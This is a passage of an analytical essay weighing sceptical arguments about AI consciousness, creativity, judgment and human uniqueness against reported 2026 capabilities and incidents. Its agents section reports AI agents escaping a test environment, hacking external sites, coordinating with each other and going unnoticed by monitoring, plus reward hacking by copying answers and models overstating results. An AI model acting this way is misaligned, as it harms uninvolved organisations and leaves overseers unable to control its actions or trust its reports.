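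The philosopher Shannon Vallor likewise writes in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024) that an AI tool is "dark inside", meaning that it feels neither pain nor love and has no sense of its place in the world. She therefore objects to the word "superhuman", which she takes to mean human but more so. Nobody calls an aeroplane superhuman for being faster than a runner. She worries that people who use the word for a machine that completes tasks will come to see themselves as slower machines for completing tasks.

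At a conference in 2023, Vallor put this to Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who had been warning lawmakers that humans might lose control to superhuman AI. Bengio interrupted to ask, "You don't think that your brain is a machine?" He then asked why a silicon machine should be unable to perform the same computations as a brain.

Vallor and Bengio were mostly arguing about different things. Vallor had asked whether doing tasks well makes something more than human, but Bengio's question is a decent reply to a claim about what AI can do. He defines superhuman AI as AI that "outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks", and on that definition the warning about losing control is about performance. Vallor may be right to reject the word "superhuman", but that is no reason to doubt the warning.

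She agrees with Bengio that putting "powerful but unpredictable and unreliable" systems into critical infrastructure and defence is dangerous, and that governing them is urgent. Her list of what AI lacks includes empathy and moral intelligence, which help stop people from hurting each other. If machines lack them, that seems a reason to be more careful with powerful machines.

### Agents, goals and responsibility

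By 2026 people were arguing about real incidents. Most involved agents, which are AI systems that choose and take actions over many steps to carry out a task. In July, 1,200 agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and datasets. The evaluation group METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research studied 70,000 of the agents' messages and found agents recruiting each other, handing out assignments and giving themselves up for the group, according to Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026).

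The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel retold this as a history of rising and falling civilisations, with "brave comrades" and an "underground brotherhood". The neuroscientist Anil Seth objected that Patel had confused a program with a person. He compared an agent following its code to water running downhill.

Norman Lewis made the case at greater length in spiked's *What everyone gets wrong about AI* (2026), after news that an OpenAI agent had hacked an Australian health-service website. He called the hack a serious breach, but he saw a contradiction in reports that agents work "independently", act on human instructions and are somehow breaking free of human control. He wrote that what people call an AI's goals are merely "success conditions" that software engineers have specified. He blamed the hack on human stupidity, and possibly also on poor engineering and weak website security.

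Lewis drew on the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Nanna Inie, who give this position its best defence. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (2026), they recall a 1976 warning by the computer scientist Drew McDermott. McDermott wrote that a researcher who names part of a program "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what needs proving, and should name it "G0034" instead and see whether anyone is still convinced. Bender and Inie argue that describing software in human terms leads people to trust it too much and obscures the role of those who built it and chose to use it, because the software becomes the subject of the sentence. They recommend describing what people use a system to do.

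Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* points out that some legislation now also describes tools as "making" consequential decisions. If a law treats the tool as the decision-maker, the company that sold it has an excuse.

The company reports give Lewis a good deal of support. OpenAI did not learn that its agents had breached Hugging Face until a week afterwards because its monitoring was inadequate, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The company also found that its training may have encouraged the behaviour. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a training run in which agents increasingly exploited their environment when their proper tools failed. One agent broke into the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and received a reward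 for completing the task.

Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, had similar problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected to the open internet. In a separate test, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave the model internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that the model exceeded the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, and affected real people and organisations. The models in both sets of tests ran without the security safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases.

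People made bad decisions at every stage, and Lewis is right that they should answer for them, but he is wrong to conclude that they were still in control. A company can be fully responsible for something it has lost control of, as the owner of a burst dam is. Nobody at OpenAI asked for an attack on Hugging Face, and nobody there knew about it for a week.

The misconfigured tests explain only part of Claude's behavior. Anthropic found that Claude also tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and that it was sometimes willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes cases outside the security tests in which Claude worked around restrictions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. The company judged the impact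 of those cases to be minimal.

One can describe the July incident without mental words, as Bender and Inie advise. OpenAI trained software on a score that sometimes rose when the software exploited a fault. It then ran 1,200 agents with too little monitoring, and they issued commands that broke into another company's computers. This description is better than the one about brave comrades because it shows where OpenAI could have acted differently. It is no more reassuring, because things without intentions can still do harm, as water does when people drown. The parcel program would jam the button whether its parcel count was called a "goal" or a "success condition".

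Avoiding human-like terms can also make AI behavior harder to discuss and predict. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told Axios that it is "extremely hard" to discuss the incident without them. If agents divide a task among themselves, a word such as "assignment" helps an engineer predict what they will do next. The water in Seth's analogy does nothing comparable when it meets a dam.

Some people who reject talk of machine agency worry about AI for other reasons. On the blog Computational Complexity (2025), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote that goal-like behaviour comes from training and is not evidence of independent agency. He worried more about people misusing AI or trusting it when they shouldn't, and he called these risks serious.

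### Which risks depend on consciousness

Nobody has established whether the agents in these incidents were conscious, but the answer makes little difference to the harmlessness inference. If they were not, as Lewis and Vallor believe, machines without consciousness have already broken into other people's computers. If they were, the argument's first premise, that machines lack consciousness, is false.

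Whether digital systems could be conscious is unsettled. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) sorted 14 objections to the idea. Many of them challenge computational functionalism, the popular view that consciousness depends on how a system processes information. Some of the objections, if correct, would still leave room for a conscious computer, some would make one very hard to build, and some would make one impossible. The researchers disagree about which objections have merit, and they recommend spreading one's confidence over the possibilities.

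They also sort the objections by what a digital system supposedly lacks. In some, such as Penrose's, it lacks the ability to produce the right outputs. That would limit what machines can do, and could make them less dangerous if a dangerous machine would need the missing ability. Other objections concern the method of computation or the physical material. Examples are the claims that consciousness requires electromagnetic fields of a certain shape, or a living body. Even if one of these is correct, we can't infer from it whether a machine can plan an attack.

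Consciousness matters most for harm to the machines. If a digital system can suffer, people who run millions of copies of it could be doing something terrible. If it can't, people might make real sacrifices to protect something that feels nothing, perhaps by refusing to switch off a dangerous system. Harm to people who fall in love with a chatbot, or whose delusions it reinforces, depends on what those people believe about it. Accidents, misuse and loss of control depend on what the machine does, whether or not it is conscious.

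### Doubts that do not depend on human uniqueness

There are better reasons to doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) argues, without mentioning consciousness, that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine, that enlarging today's language models will not be nearly enough, and that many key inventions are still missing. He dismisses the hope that models will make these inventions themselves as an idea futurists have been promoting since the 1960s.

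This is a claim about capability, and it is more careful than Dreyfus's. Newport accepts that superintelligence may be possible, though further progress could prove him wrong about how far away it is. In his short post, he mostly states the technical case rather than arguing for it, and an idea that is sixty years old can still come true. But if he is right, that is a real reason to worry less about extinction.

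Newport thinks today's systems can still do harm. He compares OpenAI's experiment to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto the interstate in the hope that one will go long enough without crashing to win a navigation contest. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" if the companies carry on as they are, and he thinks they could avoid the mayhem by following ordinary safety procedures.

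## Whether machines can create, judge and understand, 2022 to 2026

Newport thinks that nobody yet knows how to build a superintelligent machine. The AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith think they can show mathematically that nobody ever will. Their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World: Artificial Intelligence without Fear* came out in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT. In the second edition, Landgrebe and Smith (2025) kept the core argument, along with chapters on why machines will not master human language or social interaction.

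### Complex systems and conversation

The computer scientist William Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, set out their argument in steps. In a shortened form, they are:

1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to build a machine with human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts what the brain will do.
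3. Nobody can make such a model of a complex system.
4. So nobody can build a machine with human-level intelligence, and machines will never rule the world.

"Complex" is a technical term here for systems such as the weather and the economy, which engineers can't predict almost exactly as they can a clock. Averages of their past behaviour are a poor guide, what they do next may depend on events long ago, and new kinds of behaviour can appear at any time. A neural network learns from samples, so it has no stable set of examples to learn from if the behaviour keeps changing. An anonymous reviewer in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) gives the example of a tiny roundworm, whose behaviour biologists still can't model even though they have mapped the connections between all 302 of its nerve cells.

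Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, had already applied this to conversation. They argued that dialogue fits no known type of mathematical model and varies too much for any amount of training data to be enough. They added that people leave much of what they mean unsaid, so a machine cannot learn it from their words. They set consciousness aside and said they went further than Searle, because they denied that a computer could even converse as people do. When the book came out, Smith dismissed the convincing outputs of GPT-3, an early language model, as "clever parlor tricks", according to University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher* (2022). The press release also reports their view that nobody can engineer a machine to rival the cognitive performance of a crow.

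In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran Turing's game with 284 participants and analysed 1,023 games of up to five minutes each. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to act like an introverted young person who uses slang, interrogators took it for the human 73 per cent of the time. Without that persona, they did so 36 per cent of the time.

Turing predicted that interrogators would be right no more than 70 per cent of the time. Against GPT-4.5 they were right 27 per cent of the time when it used the persona and 64 per cent when it did not, so the model met his prediction either way. Against ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, they were right 77 per cent of the time.

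On any ordinary reading of their words, Landgrebe and Smith were wrong to call training a machine to "engage convincingly in human conversation" an insurmountable problem. They had said in advance, however, that they did not consider Turing's own version of the test a useful criterion, and five minutes of mostly small talk covers only a small part of what people do with language.

Rapaport had already identified two places where the argument could fail, one of which is the third step. Landgrebe and Smith show that nobody knows how to model complex systems fully, and they cite eminent physicists who doubted that anyone would find a way. They do not prove that it is mathematically impossible, as Turing did for a program that decides whether any given program will eventually stop. People before Newton and Leibniz could have made a similar case about the problems that calculus later solved.

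The second step is also weak. AI researchers do not have to copy a brain, and Rapaport argued that an imperfect model might be good enough. A self-driving car needs to be about as safe as a human driver, and nobody asks human drivers to prove they will never crash. Landgrebe and Smith answered that they had never demanded perfection, and that nobody knows how to emulate intelligence at any level of exactness. But forecasters model the weather well enough to say whether it will rain tomorrow, and a machine in a conversation arguably has an easier job, because it only has to produce one of many acceptable replies, not predict what the other person will say.

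Even if Landgrebe and Smith are right, people may still have something to fear. Rapaport remarks that a machine might miss a pun or mishandle an emergency and still "rule the world". The reviewer in Astral Codex Ten suggests a more worrying reading of the book. People often build complex systems they do not understand, so the argument may show only that nobody can guarantee the safety of an intelligent machine.

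Landgrebe and Smith also replied that ChatGPT had changed nothing. They argued that a language model can respond only to the kind of material it was trained on, whereas intelligence means coping with what is new.

### Creative work under blind judging

Whether a machine can be creative depends partly on the definition of creativity. *Human Creativity and AI*, a philosophical review (Xie, 2025), gives the standard definition as the production of ideas that are both novel and useful. Sceptics focus on the process instead, and say that any creativity belongs to the programmers. The standard definition has the advantage of being testable, because people can judge work without knowing who or what made it.

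For the 2025 paper *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon had writers trained in graduate creative-writing programmes compete with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to write excerpts of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. Then 159 readers, some of them experts, compared pairs of excerpts without knowing their origin. When the models had only instructions and examples, the experts strongly preferred the human writing, with an odds ratio for quality of 0.13, where 1 would mean no preference. After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the machine's writing, with an odds ratio of 1.87.

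These were short imitations, and a writer who can imitate a novelist may have nothing original to say. But the experts' first verdict, which some extra training reversed, could easily have been mistaken for evidence of a permanent human advantage.

Antoine Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues measured novelty more directly in *Divergent Creativity in Humans and Large Language Models*. The task was to name ten words as different from each other as possible, and a program scored how far apart their meanings were. GPT-4 scored higher than the average of 100,000 people, but the more creative half of those people scored higher on average than any model in the study. The models were old by 2026 standards, and the task measures novelty but not usefulness.

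### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics offers a better test, because a proof of an open problem is new by definition and others can check it. In 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. One was in Ramsey theory, the study of patterns that must appear in any large enough structure. The mathematician Timothy Gowers had not necessarily expected to see that problem solved in his lifetime.

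The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* reports that Gowers also noticed that almost all of the most celebrated results from language models had been counterexamples, which refute a general statement with a single case. He pointed out that the models could prove difficult statements too, and he did not conclude, as a sceptic might have, that machines were good at searching but proofs still needed people.

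On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that month, in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, that he had found it with Claude. Alpöge guided the approach, but wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", a remark quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks.

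This defeats the claim that machines cannot do original mathematics. Claude cannot have copied the proof, because nobody had one, and nobody knew how to order a machine to perform it, in Lovelace's phrase. Alpöge steered the work, and Claude had learned from mathematics that people wrote, but doctoral students also have supervisors and textbooks, and we still give them credit for original theorems. A critic can still say that Claude did not do it alone, but that is a much smaller claim.

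The result also counts against Landgrebe and Smith's reply about ChatGPT, because Claude's training material contained a great deal of mathematics but not this proof.

Penrose's Gödel argument survives because it concerns only sentences that logicians construct from a formal system's own rules, and the Riemann hypothesis is not one of them. Lean is a formal system, so Penrose could still say that people see its axioms are sound, while Lean cannot prove even that they are consistent.

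### The Fields medallists' reply

Two months before the Riemann proof, Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published a declaration that he and 24 other Fields medalists had signed. They accepted that language models can solve major open problems in many fields, but objected that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding.

The proxy used to work because solving a famous problem required new ideas, which other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify until they could teach them. A machine can now supply the solution without the rest of this process. Nobody is going to read 17 million lines of Lean, and a lecturer could not present even the 76,000-line version that followed five days later.

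People used to say that machines could not solve such problems, and Claude showed that they can. The medallists say that solving them was never the point. That is a claim about what matters, not about capability, so no theorem can refute it. Mathematicians do value proofs that explain a result more than proofs that only settle the question, so it would be unfair to call the claim a mere excuse.

In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician M. Levent Doğan agrees that understanding is the goal of mathematics, but says universities judge researchers by their publication lists. He finds it strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. In the other response, Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that standards of understanding have changed before. Mathematicians already rely on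 the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb.

Grant Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposed that universities give academic credit for "motivated explanations", much as they have for proofs of open problems. This seems sensible, but if mathematicians can recognise a good explanation, a machine might learn to write one. The claim that only people can explain mathematics is another claim about capability, and machines could refute it as they refuted the last one.

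The medallists described the trouble in mathematics as part of a wider problem affecting "the whole of society", and did not conclude that AI is harmless. Five days later, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society wrote to its president about the possible threat from AI to humanity's existence. Ben Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, explained that mathematicians can see for themselves, without relying on AI companies, how fast AI is developing, and that they should be very worried.

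### Judgment

The best recent evidence for a human advantage concerns judgment. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent against that standard and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

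A month earlier, in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch had asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 only 2 per cent. Both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method, so their scores are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it.

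These results are evidence against the view that AI has already replaced researchers. They also fit the mathematical results fairly well. Lean can check a proof automatically, so a model can try an enormous number of approaches and see which ones work. No program can check in the same way whether a finding is important, and Epoch's staff had to judge that themselves. This is a good reason to expect AI's judgment to improve more slowly than its mathematics.

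Epoch measured particular models in particular months, so its scores are no reason to expect that machines' judgment will never improve. Anyone who infers a permanent limit from them repeats the mistake that Turing described and Dreyfus made, of judging all machines by the existing ones. Epoch's graders can evidently tell good research from bad, and an engineer could use verdicts like theirs to train a model. Someone who claims the limit is permanent would have to explain why that training must fail.

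A capable machine can be dangerous even if its judgment is poor. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were good at hacking, and better judgment might have kept them from breaking in.

### Why the boundary moves

Turing suspected that people want to believe they are necessarily superior to machines, and psychologists have since tested a similar idea. Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin noticed that people discussing AlphaGo's victories tended to turn to what AI still could not do. The psychologists listed 20 human attributes, ten that AI seemed to share, such as using logic and language, and ten that seemed distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour and feeling love. Simmons (2023) reports in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* that about 800 people then read an article about either advances in AI or the remarkable attributes of trees, and rated how essential each attribute is to being human.

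Those who had read about AI rated the distinctively human attributes as more essential to human nature. The result held up across further experiments, and the five studies had 5,111 participants in all. Santoro and Monin had also expected people to downgrade the attributes that machines share, but those who read about AI still considered logic as central to human nature as before. The experiments therefore support only part of the complaint about moving goalposts.

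The effect may also have changed since then. In their summary for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, Santoro and Monin note that they collected their data in the months before ChatGPT became well known, and ask whether people who now use such tools every day still feel threatened.

*Defending humankind* (Millet, Buehler and colleagues, 2023) reports four experiments with 1,708 participants, who liked the same artwork less when its label said that AI had made it. They also considered it less creative and felt less awe. According to VU Amsterdam, the researchers assigned the labels at random, so the quality of the art cannot explain the difference. The effect was stronger among people who believed that only humans can be creative. PsyPost (2023) notes that the experiments did not establish why, and that all the participants came from two Western countries. Even so, the results are a reason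 to hide the labels when comparing human and machine creativity, as Chakrabarty and his colleagues did.

No study seems to have directly tested whether belief in human uniqueness makes people less worried about AI. It might make them more worried. Millet and colleagues describe AI art as a threat to people who think humans are unique, and people who feel threatened by a machine may well think it dangerous.

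Even if psychologists found that people accept Landgrebe and Smith's conclusion because it comforts them, that would not change whether the mathematics is sound. AI companies profit when people believe that machines can do anything, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in announcing that Claude had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but the proof is still correct.
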